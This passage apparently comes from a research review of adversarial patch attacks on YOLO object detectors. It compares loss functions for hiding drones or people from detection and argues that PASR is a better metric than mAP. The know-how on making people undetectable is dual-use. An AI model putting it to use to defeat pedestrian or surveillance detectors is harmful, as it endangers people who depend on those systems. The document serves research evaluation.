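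Gazit and colleagues use a loss with two terms. The first lowers the hidden class's score on boxes that match the target drone, and the second penalises any change in the scores of the other classes. A loss based on mAP over all classes would reward the attack for changing those scores.

Cao and colleagues aim to leave no box on a person. They multiply a candidate's objectness, its "person" score and its IoU with the largest person in the image, then minimise the highest product among the ten most confident candidates. The attack needs to target both confidence and IoU. In a pilot test, minimising IoU alone reduced it to about 0.6 but left the confidence high enough for the person to still be detected. Minimising confidence alone can let a less accurate box survive in place of the best one.

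With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, P³A beat T-SEA on both PASR and mAP for all eight detectors in the main comparison. P³A also pads its training images to imitate the small pedestrians in driving scenes, so the new loss may not account for all of the improvement. For patches made on YOLOv4-tiny and tested on YOLOv3, P³A had the higher PASR (56.7% against 47.9%), but T-SEA reduced mAP further (to 35.1%, against 40.6% for P³A). A tester choosing between these two patches by mAP would have picked T-SEA's, which completely hid a person in fewer images.
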